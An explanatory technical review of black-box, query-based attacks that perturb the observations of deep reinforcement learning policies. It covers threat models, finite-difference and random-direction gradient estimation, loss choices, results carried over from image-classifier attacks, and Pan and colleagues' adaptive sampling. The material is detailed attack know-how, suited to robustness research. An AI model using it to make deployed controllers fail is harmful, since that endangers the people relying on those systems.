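# Query-based zeroth-order observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies

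## What can an attacker see and change when it can only query a policy?

Query-based zeroth-order observation attacks make a trained reinforcement learning system fail by altering what it observes. The attacker has no access to the system's internal parameters, so it submits inputs and compares the outputs to find a small change to the input that will lead to a bad decision. In optimisation, a zeroth-order method uses only a function's values, while a first-order method also uses its gradient, which gives how fast the output changes with each input number.

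### Policies, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that makes decisions, through its interaction with an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. At every time step the environment has a state, which in the video game Pong is the position and velocity of the ball and the positions of the paddles. The agent receives an observation, which often shows only part of the state. A single image of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The agent then chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state and produces a reward, a number that is positive in Pong when the agent wins a point and negative when it loses one. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many authors discount the return, computing r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards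 count for less.

A policy maps observations to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return (Schott, Delas and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*). In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The victim policy is the trained policy under attack, and its weights stay fixed while the attacker queries it. In each query, the attacker submits one input and reads back one output.

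A deep Q-network (DQN) is a value network that estimates a Q-value for each available action, which is the expected discounted return from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C, TRPO and PPO, among others, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. Robot control usually needs continuous actions, so the network outputs a vector of real numbers, such as one torque per joint.

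*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard Atari input. It converts each game image to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, rescales brightness to between 0 and 1, and stacks the last four images so that the network can detect motion. The policy therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers per decision, and the attacker may change any of them.

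### What the attacker changes

An observation perturbation is a small change added to the policy's input. Most work limits it with a perturbation bound, epsilon, the largest change allowed to any one input value. With epsilon at 0.01, each of the 28,224 values can move up or down by as much as 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image and too small for a person to notice. Bounds vary across this literature. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used 0.005 and 0.01 on Atari games but 0.05 and 0.1 on a driving simulator.

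Some papers measure the size of a perturbation in other ways. Huang and colleagues also limited the total change summed over all inputs to epsilon times the number of inputs. At epsilon 0.001 that limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white, and this concentrated kind of perturbation did the most damage in their tests. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, counted altered pixels, down to a single one. When a robot's observation is a list of joint angles and speeds, the values have no natural common scale, so *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets a separate limit for each environment, in the raw units of the sensors.

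The perturbation changes the agent's observation, not the environment. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the attack adds a fake ball below the real one in the agent's view of the Pong screen. The real ball's path doesn't change, but the agent misreads the screen and loses the point. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalizes this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with ν(s), the agent samples its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the next state depends on the true state s and the action. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) keeps this definition and treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which the adversary knows the true state and the agent does not.

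So the harm has to pass through the agent's choices. Schott and colleagues draw the consequence: a perturbation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the decision at that step. (A policy with memory complicates this, as the end of the section explains.)

### What the attacker wants, and what it optimises instead

The attacker's real goal is to lower the agent's return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary for a policy as the one that minimizes the policy's expected discounted return from every state. Finding this adversary is a planning problem, because the best perturbation now may have no effect on reward for fifty steps but then leave the agent in a state it can't recover from.

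Query attacks mostly avoid planning and instead optimise a proxy objective that the attacker can compute at a single time step, usually a change in the victim's action. Qu and colleagues first write the problem as minimising the sum of rewards over the episode, then replace it with maximising, at each step, the discrepancy between the policy's action probabilities with and without the perturbation. They justify this with Bellman's principle of optimality, arguing that if the victim was playing optimally and the perturbation changes its action at any point, what follows can no longer be optimal.

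The argument holds only if the victim is already optimal, and it does not establish how large the loss is. When the ball in Pong is travelling away from the agent, a wrong paddle move may not affect the score. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that a single wrong action does not usually cause an agent serious trouble. A large shift in probabilities also need not change the action. If the probabilities of two actions go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.45, an agent that always picks the likeliest action still makes the same choice. Qu and colleagues do address this second gap, by measuring the highest probability among the other actions minus the probability of the original one. Once that difference is positive, the action has switched.

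In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute the exact gradient of the proxy, the network's preference for its chosen action. Huang and colleagues, among the first to try this on reinforcement learning policies, used the gradient to move every input value by epsilon in the direction that most reduces that preference. In many of their cases, an epsilon of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image and is lost in conversion to that format, so an attacker who can write only ordinary image files could not deliver it.

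Without the weights, an attacker can train a substitute policy, use its gradients to compute a perturbation, and apply that perturbation to the victim. Such perturbations often transfer poorly. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the substitute's gradients and the way the victim makes decisions, and to the perturbations overfitting the substitute. An attacker that can query the victim doesn't have to rely on transfer, but how much it learns depends on what the victim returns.

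### Four kinds of feedback

The table orders the possible outputs from richest to poorest, with invented numbers for one moment in a game of Pong.

| Feedback | What the attacker reads | Where it would be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | up 0.82, stay 0.79, down 0.31 | A copy of a value network whose last layer the attacker can read |
| Action probabilities | up 0.70, stay 0.25, down 0.05 | A copy of a policy network, or a service that reports a confidence with each decision |
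| Chosen action | "up"; for a robot, a vector of torques | A sealed program that shows only its moves, or a machine under observation from outside |
| Episode return | a final score of −3 | A system whose results are visible and whose individual decisions are not |

The entries in the right-hand column are inferences, because authors in this field rarely tie their assumptions to a product. Pan and colleagues come closest. They call query access realistic and mention an executable copy shipped to customers, or an online service, but they do not discuss which outputs either would reveal. A vendor has little reason to expose Q-values, and most published attacks on discrete-action games need at least action probabilities.

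Score feedback covers both action values and action probabilities. Action values are more informative because they are in units of return, so they show how much the choice of action matters. In the table, "stay" is nearly as good as "up", but "down" is much worse. Pan and colleagues use action values this way, looking for a perturbation that pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest value. Probabilities from a network trained to output them show only how strongly the policy prefers each action, and a policy can put 0.99 on "up" even when the choice hardly matters. An attacker can always turn action values into something like probabilities with a softmax, a function that maps a list of numbers to positive numbers that sum to 1, as Huang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues did for their DQN victims.

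How much an attacker learns from action-only feedback depends heavily on whether the actions are discrete. A label such as "up" stays the same under almost every small change to the input, so most queries return nothing new. Huang and colleagues had the same problem in the white-box setting, where the gradient of a DQN's final choice is zero for almost all inputs, so they needed the softmax. A continuous action, such as a vector of torques, generally changes a little whenever the input does, so action-only feedback is much less of a handicap for continuous control than its place in the table suggests.

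Return-only feedback gives the attacker one number after hundreds or thousands of decisions, with no indication of which perturbation caused it. But it is the only one of the four kinds of feedback that directly measures the attacker's goal.

Published threat models combine these kinds of access. Huang, Jin and colleagues' *SEBA* (2025) attacks robot controllers that work from camera images. The victim returns only actions, but the attacker also sees the reward at every step. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) also assumes that the attacker observes the victim's rewards perfectly. An attacker who sees step-by-step rewards has much more information than one who learns only the final score, but labels such as "black-box" are used for both.

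### A copy on the attacker's desk, or a system in motion

Pan and colleagues' two examples, the shipped executable and the online service, differ in a way that matters more than the kind of feedback.

An attacker with a copy of the policy can query it offline without limit. It can submit the same observation ten thousand times, each with a different perturbation, without affecting the real environment. To optimise a one-step proxy, it needs only the copy and some recorded observations. To measure the effect on return, it also needs a copy of the environment in which to run whole episodes, and *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* assumes the attacker has one. Such a copy is easy to get for an Atari game, but for a warehouse robot or a trading system it may be harder to get than the copy of the policy.

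In a live system, the victim acts on one observation per time step, and the attacker cannot go back to test a different perturbation. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore assume an attacker that can neither reset the environment nor return to an earlier state. It must also have each perturbation ready before the next observation arrives, which leaves under 17 milliseconds at 60 images a second. They judge that query-based attacks cannot run in real time under these constraints. Pan and colleagues partly agree. In their comparison of methods, they mark the basic query attack "too slow" but rate as real-time a variant that computes one perturbation from the first few frames and reuses it.

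An online service falls between a copy and a live system. If it answers arbitrary inputs without acting on them, the attacker can repeat a query as with a copy, though price and rate limits may restrict the number of queries and someone may read the logs. If the instance being queried also steers the vehicle, the service is a live system.

Many query attacks require the attacker both to query the policy and to alter its live observations. In the scheme Schott and colleagues describe, the attacker intercepts the live observation, queries the policy through a separate interface until it finds a good perturbation, and then passes the altered observation to the agent. This works if the interface exposes the same policy and the search finishes in time. In a simulator, the second condition is met automatically because the game does not advance until the agent acts.

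Recent work distinguishes more clearly between training the attacker and running the attack. Huang, Jin and colleagues report three counts for *SEBA*: environment steps during the attacker's training, victim queries during that training, and victim queries per step during the attack. The last is zero because a trained generator network produces the perturbations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* never queries the victim beyond its normal run. Its attacker learns from prerecorded demonstrations of the task and runs its search on its own substitute policy at each step, so it is not strictly a query-based attack.

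### Policies with memory

Repeating a query is simple only if the policy gives the same output for the same input, and the output of a policy with memory also depends on earlier inputs. The four-image stack is the mildest case. If the attacker can submit the whole stack, it holds the three older images constant and varies the newest. If the stacking happens inside a sealed program, each image the attacker submits pushes out the oldest one. After four trial queries, the stack contains only the attacker's variants of a single moment, so a moving ball appears stationary. To compare queries cleanly, the attacker has to restore the memory before each one or replay the real images that led up to that moment.

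Recurrent networks can take more inputs to query because they carry an internal summary of all their past inputs. If the attacker cannot save and reload that summary, each query at step 200 requires feeding in the episode again up to that point, a total of 200 inputs.

Memory also restricts what the attacker can change on a live system, because the older images are already in the agent's memory by the time the attacker has computed a perturbation. Zhao and colleagues therefore let their attacker alter only the newest image, a quarter of the stacked input, and Tekgul and Marchal let theirs read the agent's memory but not write to it. An experiment that optimises a fresh perturbation over all four images at every step assumes write access, and Tekgul and Marchal point out that an attacker with that access could simply overwrite the memory.

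Frame stacking can also help the attacker. A perturbed image stays in the stack for three more decisions, so it can alter a later action even if it doesn't change the current one. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of delayed effect in a "time-bomb" attack, in which a change to the current input flips an action a chosen number of steps later.

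## How can a gradient be estimated from outputs alone?

An attacker that has a copy of the victim policy that returns scores, and can restore the policy's memory before each query, can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute exactly. It does this by changing a few input values at a time and recording how the scores change. Most research on these methods tries to reduce the number of queries needed.

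The observation s is a list of d numbers, and the loss L(s) is a single number that the attacker computes from the policy's output and tries to minimize. A simple choice for L is Qu and colleagues' measure with its sign reversed, which is the policy's score for its original action minus its highest score for any other action. This difference falls below zero when the action switches.

### One input at a time

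To find out how L depends on input i, the attacker raises that input by a small amount δ and queries, then lowers it by δ and queries again. The central difference is

[L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / (2δ),

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Taylor's theorem gives the error. With L′, L″ and L‴ for the first three derivatives along input i,

L(s + δeᵢ) = L + δL′ + (δ²/2)L″ + (δ³/6)L‴ + …

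L(s − δeᵢ) = L − δL′ + (δ²/2)L″ − (δ³/6)L‴ + …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of L(s − δeᵢ) from that of L(s + δeᵢ) cancels the L and L″ terms, and dividing by 2δ leaves L′ + (δ²/6)L‴ plus smaller terms. The error is of order δ², so halving δ cuts it to about a quarter. A one-sided difference, [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s)] / δ, keeps the L″ term, so its error is of order δ. But it reuses the query at s for every input, so estimating the gradient over d inputs takes d + 1 queries instead of 2d.

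Either way, the number of queries grows with the number of inputs. Pan and colleagues use the central difference on a single 84 by 84 game image, which has 7,056 pixels and so needs 14,112 queries. The full four-image stack would need 56,448. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates that one gradient for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 inputs, takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may take hundreds of gradient steps.

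After estimating the gradient as ĝ, the attacker usually takes the signed step that Huang and colleagues took with the exact gradient: s′ = s − ε·sign(ĝ). If L were exactly linear, no other perturbation within the bound would lower it further, because each input would affect L independently and have its largest effect when changed by the full ε. The step uses only the signs of the slopes, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason that rough estimates are good enough.

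### A policy with three inputs

Take a policy with two actions and three inputs, and let the first action's score exceed the second's by

z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃.

At s = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) the difference is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the policy picks the first action. The attacker, who doesn't know the formula, uses z as the loss, sets δ to 0.01 and makes six queries.

| Input | z with the input raised | z with the input lowered | Estimated slope |
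|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.040 / 0.02 = 2 |
| s₂ | 0.190 | 0.210 | −0.020 / 0.02 = −1 |
| s₃ | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.010 / 0.02 = 0.5 |

The slopes are exact here because z is linear. To lower z, the attacker decreases s₁, increases s₂ and decreases s₃. With a bound of ε = 0.05, it submits (0.05, 0.25, 0.35), and z drops to 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.175 = 0.025, so the policy still picks the first action. With ε = 0.06, it submits (0.04, 0.26, 0.34), z becomes −0.01, and the action flips. The step lowers z by 3.5 for each unit of ε, so the action flips once ε exceeds 0.2 / 3.5, or about 0.057.

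A step of 0.05 removes seven eighths of the first action's lead, but a policy that always takes its most likely action still chooses the same one. If the policy instead samples its actions, with z as the log-odds, the same step lowers the chance of the first action from 55% to just over 50%.

### Random directions

Two queries per input is too many when there are thousands of inputs. The attacker can instead move all the inputs at once. It draws a list u of d random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

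[L(s + δu) − L(s − δu)] / (2δ).

For small δ this is close to u·g = u₁g₁ + … + u_d g_d, the slope of L along u, where g is the true gradient. Multiplying that number by u turns it back into a list of d values. The attacker repeats this for q directions and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ (slope along uⱼ) × uⱼ.

The estimate takes 2q queries, whatever the size of d. It is right on average because entry i of (u·g)u is uᵢ²gᵢ plus cross terms of the form uᵢuₖgₖ, where uᵢ² has mean 1 and the cross terms average to zero. In any one estimate, though, each entry has d − 1 cross terms and only one true term, so noise dominates.

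The cosine between ĝ and g measures how much. It is ĝ·g / (|ĝ||g|), which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average of ĝ·g is |g|². For |ĝ|², write out the square of the sum over q directions. Each of the q(q − 1) products of two different directions averages |g|². Each of the q products of a direction with itself averages (d + 2)|g|², because a random u has a squared length of about d. Adding these up and dividing by q² gives |g|²(q + d + 1)/q, and so

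cosine ≈ √(q / (q + d + 1)).

For d = 7,056 input dimensions and q = 100 random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. Reaching 0.5 takes about 2,350 directions, or 4,700 queries. *QEBA* (2020) proves the same square-root behaviour for attacks that work along a classifier's decision boundary. The expected cosine for B perpendicular random directions in m dimensions approaches c√(B/m) as the step shrinks, with c between 0.64 and 1.

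The three-input policy shows how noisy these estimates can be. Along u = (1, 1, −1), the slope of z is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so two queries give the estimate (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Two of its three signs are wrong, but the signed step still lowers z by 0.5 per unit of ε. Two more queries along (1, −1, −1) find a slope of 2.5, and the average of the two estimates is (1.5, −1, −1.5). Now only the last sign is wrong, and the step lowers z by 2.5 per unit of ε. This method has little use with only three inputs, since six queries give all three components of the gradient.

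### Why a poor estimate can be enough

Measuring 100 randomly chosen pixels with the same 200 queries would also give a root-mean-square cosine with the true gradient of √(100/7,056), or about 0.12. Random directions therefore provide no more information per query than single pixels do. Their advantage comes from the signed step, which is more effective when it moves every input a little.

Suppose all 7,056 pixels have slopes of the same size m, some positive and some negative. A signed step with the exact gradient lowers L by 7,056εm. An attacker who measures 100 pixels and moves only those lowers L by 100εm. An estimate from 100 random directions lets the attacker move every pixel, but each entry is the true slope plus noise about 8.4 times as large, so its sign is right only about 54.7% of the time. Right signs still outnumber wrong ones by 9.5% of 7,056, or about 670, so L falls by roughly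 670εm. Random signs chosen without any queries would change L by something like 84εm, up or down. In this idealised case, the 200-query estimate needs a bound about ten times as large as the exact gradient does to do the same damage. Real gradients are uneven, which helps the attacker because noise is less likely to flip the signs of the largest slopes.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurate an attacker's gradient estimate must be. They took the true gradient on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, kept a random 20% of its signs, and set the other 80% at random, which leaves about 60% of the signs correct. A single signed step with ε = 0.05 then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. In the equal-slopes case with 7,056 inputs, an attacker would need about 450 directions, or 900 queries, to get 60% of the signs right. The bound in this test is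 five to ten times what Pan and colleagues allowed on Atari, so the success rate does not carry over to game policies.

It also helps to take many small steps and estimate the gradient again after each one. The errors in separate estimates are independent and partly cancel, while the components along the true gradient add up. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, took steps of 0.01 and, after each one, clipped the image back to within 0.05 of the original in every pixel. With a fixed query budget, more queries per estimate leave fewer steps. They used 50 queries per estimate, in 25 mirrored pairs, on a classifier with 268,203 inputs. By the formula above, each estimate has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. The median attack succeeded after about 230 estimates.

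### How far to move the input

The Taylor argument favours a tiny δ, but the computer's arithmetic doesn't. Every reported value of L carries some error from rounding or randomness. If that error is at most η, the difference of two values can be off by 2η, and dividing by 2δ turns this into η/δ, which grows as δ shrinks. With M as a bound on the third derivative, the total error is at most

Mδ²/6 + η/δ,

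which is smallest at δ = (3η/M)^(1/3). Taking M = 1 for illustration, single-precision arithmetic with an error around 10⁻⁷ puts the best δ near 0.007. A service that rounds its probabilities to three decimals has η = 0.0005, and the best δ is then about 0.11.

Rounding can completely hide the effect of a small perturbation. If z is the log-odds of the first action in the three-input policy, that action has probability 0.5498. Moving s₁ by 0.0001 either way gives 0.5499 and 0.5498, and a service that prints three decimals returns 0.550 both times. The attacker concludes that s₁ has no effect, although it has the largest effect of the three inputs. With δ = 0.01, the service returns 0.555 and 0.545, and the estimated slope of 0.5 is close to the true 0.495.

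The input side has the same problem. Chen and colleagues used changes of 0.0001 in all their experiments, and Ilyas and colleagues used random noise of typical size 0.001 in their ImageNet attack. An interface that accepts only 8-bit image files would round away nearly all of either change. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used 0.01, and *Prior Convictions* treats δ as a parameter to tune. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives how many samples and what radius a descent method needs when the function is noisy. For random-direction methods, its guarantee holds at each step only with some probability. If L were an episode return, it would be far noisier than a score, and the trade-off would be much harsher.

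A larger δ can also help when the loss is jagged, as it can be in a neural network, because a difference over a wide interval is little affected by small ripples. With Gaussian directions, the estimator targets the gradient of a Gaussian-weighted average of L around s. Uesato and colleagues suggest that such finite changes can be more informative than an exact gradient, which describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood.

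### Which loss to estimate

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of label y; *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (2022) gives it in this form. An attacker on a policy can raise −log p for the victim's current action or lower it for a chosen target action. The alternative is the margin loss, which is the current action's score minus the highest score among the other actions.

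With two actions and exact arithmetic, all of these give the same signed step, since each either always rises or always falls as z increases. They differ in the size of the signal. If the policy gives its current action probability p, a small change in z changes log p by only 1 − p times as much. At p = 0.9999, the change in log p is ten thousand times smaller than the change in z, and rounding may hide it. The cross-entropy to the other action doesn't have this problem because its slope in z is p, which is close to 1.

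The margin has a slope of 1 throughout, but it is computed from logits, the raw scores that the network produces before the softmax. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute it, because the softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so log p₁ − log p₂ = z₁ − z₂. Chen and colleagues built their loss this way and found the logarithm essential, since a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class. Uesato and colleagues also use the margin, reasoning that logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. A DQN's action values can go straight into the margin.

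With more than two actions, the margin is usually easier to push below zero than a targeted loss, because any other action can overtake the original one, not just a chosen target. A targeted loss makes sense when the attacker knows which action does the most harm, as Pan and colleagues do when they read the action values.

### The methods came from image classifiers

ZOO (Chen et al., 2017) showed that finite differences could match a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 96.8% of targeted ones. The better of two substitute-network attacks succeeded in 76.1% and 11.5%, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target.

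ZOO never estimates a full gradient. At each iteration it picks 128 inputs, estimates their slopes with two queries each, and updates only those. For the Inception-v3 classifier on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also searched for a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarged it to the size of the image, which cut 268,203 unknowns to 3,072. A limit of 1,500 iterations allowed 192,000 slopes, or 384,000 queries, and 88.9% of the untargeted attacks succeeded. Harder cases cost much more. To make the network label a bagel as a grand piano, they started from the small grid, enlarged it twice, and sampled more often where earlier changes had been large. The first success came at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. (Pan and colleagues later carried the idea of adaptive pixel sampling over to policies.)

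Within a year, attacks began estimating gradients along random directions instead of one pixel at a time. *AutoZOOM* (2018) uses one random direction per step until the attack first succeeds, then averages over several directions to shrink the perturbation. The attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that samples points around the current one and moves towards the better ones. With Gaussian samples in mirrored pairs, NES is the random-direction estimator derived above. On Inception-v3, the attack reached a randomly chosen target class in 99.2% of 1,000 attempts, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that it was two to three orders of magnitude more query-efficient than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO, which limits a different measure of perturbation size.

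Uesato and colleagues did run the methods side by side. Their own choice was simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a technique from 1992 that draws each entry of u as +1 or −1. On a ResNet-50 classifier with 75% accuracy and a bound of two brightness steps out of 255, they varied the number of finite-difference estimates per step, with up to 300 steps:

| Estimates per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under NES | Accuracy under ZOO |
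|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In Uesato and colleagues' comparison, SPSA and NES perform indistinguishably. This fits the formula, since the cosine for ±1 directions is √(q / (q + d − 1)), almost the same as for Gaussian ones. ZOO does worse, as expected from the argument about signed steps, because it changes few pixels at a time. However, the comparison puts ZOO at a disadvantage by leaving out its small grid and weighted sampling. On CIFAR-10, SPSA reduced accuracy to below 5% after 2,048 queries.

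Two results from testing defences with SPSA bear on policies. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step with no useful gradient. The classifier kept 15% accuracy against perturbations computed on the undefended network but 0% against SPSA, which treats the compression as part of the function it queries. An attacker on a game policy can treat the conversion to greyscale and the shrinking to 84 by 84 pixels the same way. In the other test, a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples kept 47% accuracy against an exact-gradient attack and 51% against SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood the exact-gradient attack but were misclassified under SPSA. Where the true gradient is informative, estimating it from queries gives the attacker almost no advantage.

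### Reusing what earlier queries found

NES and SPSA estimate each gradient from scratch. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is close to the best possible estimator when queries are few and nothing is known about the gradient. But they observe that an attacker does know something about the gradient in advance. Gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so averaging the gradient over square tiles roughly preserves its direction.

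Their method takes its framework from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the outcome of the move it made. The attacker keeps an estimate v of the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction u and queries the classifier on two copies of the image, one moved a short way along v + δu and the other along v − δu. It then shifts v towards whichever of the two gave the higher loss, moves the image a small step along the updated v, and carries v into the next round. As before, each round takes two queries and gives one slope, but every slope now contributes to later estimates. To use the tiles, the attacker stores v at a lower resolution and enlarges it before each query.

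Ilyas and colleagues compared both variants with NES in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries. NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest. Reusing earlier gradients cut failures to 11.6%. The average rose slightly to 1,781 because it included harder images on which NES had failed, and on the images where NES succeeded it was 1,214. Adding tiles cut failures to 4.6% and the average to 1,117, or 703 on the images where NES succeeded.

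Dividing an 84 by 84 game image into tiles of 4 by 4 pixels would leave 441 unknowns. An estimate from 100 directions would then have a cosine of about 0.43 with the tiled gradient, compared with 0.12 with the full gradient if no tiles were used. Whether that helps depends on how well the tiled gradient matches the real one. Photographs are smooth over large areas, but the ball in Pong is a few pixels wide, and a tile could easily blur the part of the image that matters.

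A substitute model can also supply a starting guess. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) builds each random direction as √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·w, where v is the substitute's gradient scaled to length 1 and w is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the attacker ignores the substitute, to 1, where it queries only along v.

The published counts for the classifier attacks measure different things, so the table can't serve as a ranking.

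| Method | Task | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Any wrong label, Inception-v3 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% success |
| NES, 2018 | Random target label, Inception-v3 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% success |
| SPSA, 2018 | Any wrong label, CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | Accuracy below 5% |
| NES, rerun for *Prior Convictions* | Any wrong label, Inception-v3 | Mean 1,735 over successes | 77.8% success |
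| Bandits with both kinds of reuse, 2018 | Any wrong label, Inception-v3 | Mean 1,117 over successes | 95.4% success |

These figures are eight or nine years old. An attacker in 2026 can do at least as well, since the methods are public, but the figures don't establish the fewest queries an attack needs now. The estimator is still current. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), a paper on defence from October, models the attacker as using the same loop of drawing a Gaussian direction, estimating the gradient and stepping against it. Its convergence bound shrinks with the square root of the number of steps and grows with the number of inputs. The bound is a long-run guarantee and doesn't give the number of queries a present-day attack needs against a particular network.

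## How well have finite-difference attacks worked on reinforcement learning policies?

Attackers have fooled image classifiers by estimating gradients from differences between outputs, but few researchers have tried this on reinforcement learning policies. According to Schott and colleagues, most methods for attacking a policy without its weights train an imitation of the policy and use the imitation's gradients. The main exception is the work of Pan and colleagues, first posted in 2019 and published in revised form in 2022. Their basic attack estimates a new gradient for every frame the policy sees.

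Pan and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on three tasks with image input: the Atari games Pong and Enduro (a car race), and TORCS, a driving simulator in which the policy picks one of nine combinations of steering and speed. They also attacked two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, which they trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG trains two networks. The actor maps an observation to a vector of torques, and the critic estimates the return from applying given torques in a given state. The score for every task is the total reward over the first 500 frames. (Pan and colleagues also reused one perturbation over many frames and tried a printed patch on a small real robot, but the per-frame attacks are the direct test of the gradient estimate.)

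### The action the attacker aims for

At each frame, the attacker picks the action with the lowest value, a_t = argminₐ Q(s, a), and looks for a perturbation that moves the policy towards it. The loss is the cross-entropy to a_t for discrete actions, and the squared distance ‖π(s) − a_t‖² between the policy's action vector and the target for continuous actions. The attacker lowers this loss using central differences.

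This works naturally with a deep Q-network, whose outputs are the action values. One query on the clean frame gives the worst action, and a softmax turns the values into the probabilities that the cross-entropy needs. (The printed formula has an argmax in front of the softmax. Taken literally, it would return only the chosen action, and nearly all the finite differences would be zero. The experiments must have used the probabilities.)

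On the robots, the same loss assumes much more access. A DDPG actor outputs torques but no values. The values come from the critic, which a developer needs during training but has no reason to include in a shipped controller. Even with the critic, the attacker has to solve a separate optimisation problem at every time step to find the torque vector with the lowest value. Pan and colleagues describe an attacker who only queries the victim and reads its output. For continuous control, that attacker would have to obtain or train a critic, so the HalfCheetah and Hopper results don't measure how well the attack works when the attacker sees only actions.

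### Probing where the slopes are large

Pan and colleagues use adaptive sampling to avoid making 14,112 queries for every image. A convolutional network processes its input patch by patch, so they expect pixels with large slopes to lie close together. The attacker sets a threshold θ and then works as follows.

1. Choose k pixels at random and estimate the slope at each one with two queries.
2. Keep the pixels whose slope is at least θ in absolute value.
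3. Estimate the slopes at the neighbours of those pixels, skipping any already measured.
4. Keep the neighbours whose slope is at least θ, and go back to step 3 until n rounds are complete.

Pixels that the search never reaches keep an estimated slope of zero, so a signed step leaves them unchanged.

The weak point is how Pan and colleagues define a neighbour. They treat the image as one list of d numbers, and the neighbour of entry i is entry i + 1. If the list runs along the rows, the search only moves right, one pixel each round, until it reaches the end of a row and jumps to the start of the next.

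If the large slopes fill a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and a random probe lands inside it, the search follows that row to the patch's right edge and finds an average of 2.5 of the 16 large slopes, counting the first. A search that checked all four adjacent pixels would find all 16.

The published query counts don't fit this rule well. At a bound of 0.05, going from 40 to 100 rounds added about 2,400 queries per frame, enough to cover 1,200 pixels, or 20 new pixels per extra round. A rightward search still running at round 60 must have crossed 60 consecutive pixels with slopes above the threshold, which is most of an 84-pixel row. Either the threshold was low enough for long stretches of the image to pass, or the code used a different neighbour rule from the one in the text.

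### What the lemma and the error bound establish

Lemma 1 gives a condition under which adaptive sampling finds pixels with large slopes at a higher rate than random probing. Let P_random be the share of all pixels with slopes of at least θ, and P_SFD the share of the adaptive method's probes that land on such pixels. (SFD is Pan and colleagues' abbreviation for the method.) Assume that the slopes of neighbouring pixels differ by at most β, and let p₁ be the probability that a pixel with a slope between θ and θ + β has a neighbour with a slope below θ. If p₁ < 1 − P_random, then P_SFD > P_random.

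The proof follows one round to the next. Suppose a round finds A pixels with slopes above θ + β and B pixels with slopes between θ and θ + β. The neighbours of the A pixels must have slopes of at least θ, because a slope can't drop by more than β from one pixel to the next. The neighbours of the B pixels do so with probability 1 − p₁. The next round probes A + B neighbours, and the share with large slopes is

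[A + (1 − p₁)B] / (A + B) = 1 − p₁B / (A + B) ≥ 1 − p₁ > P_random.

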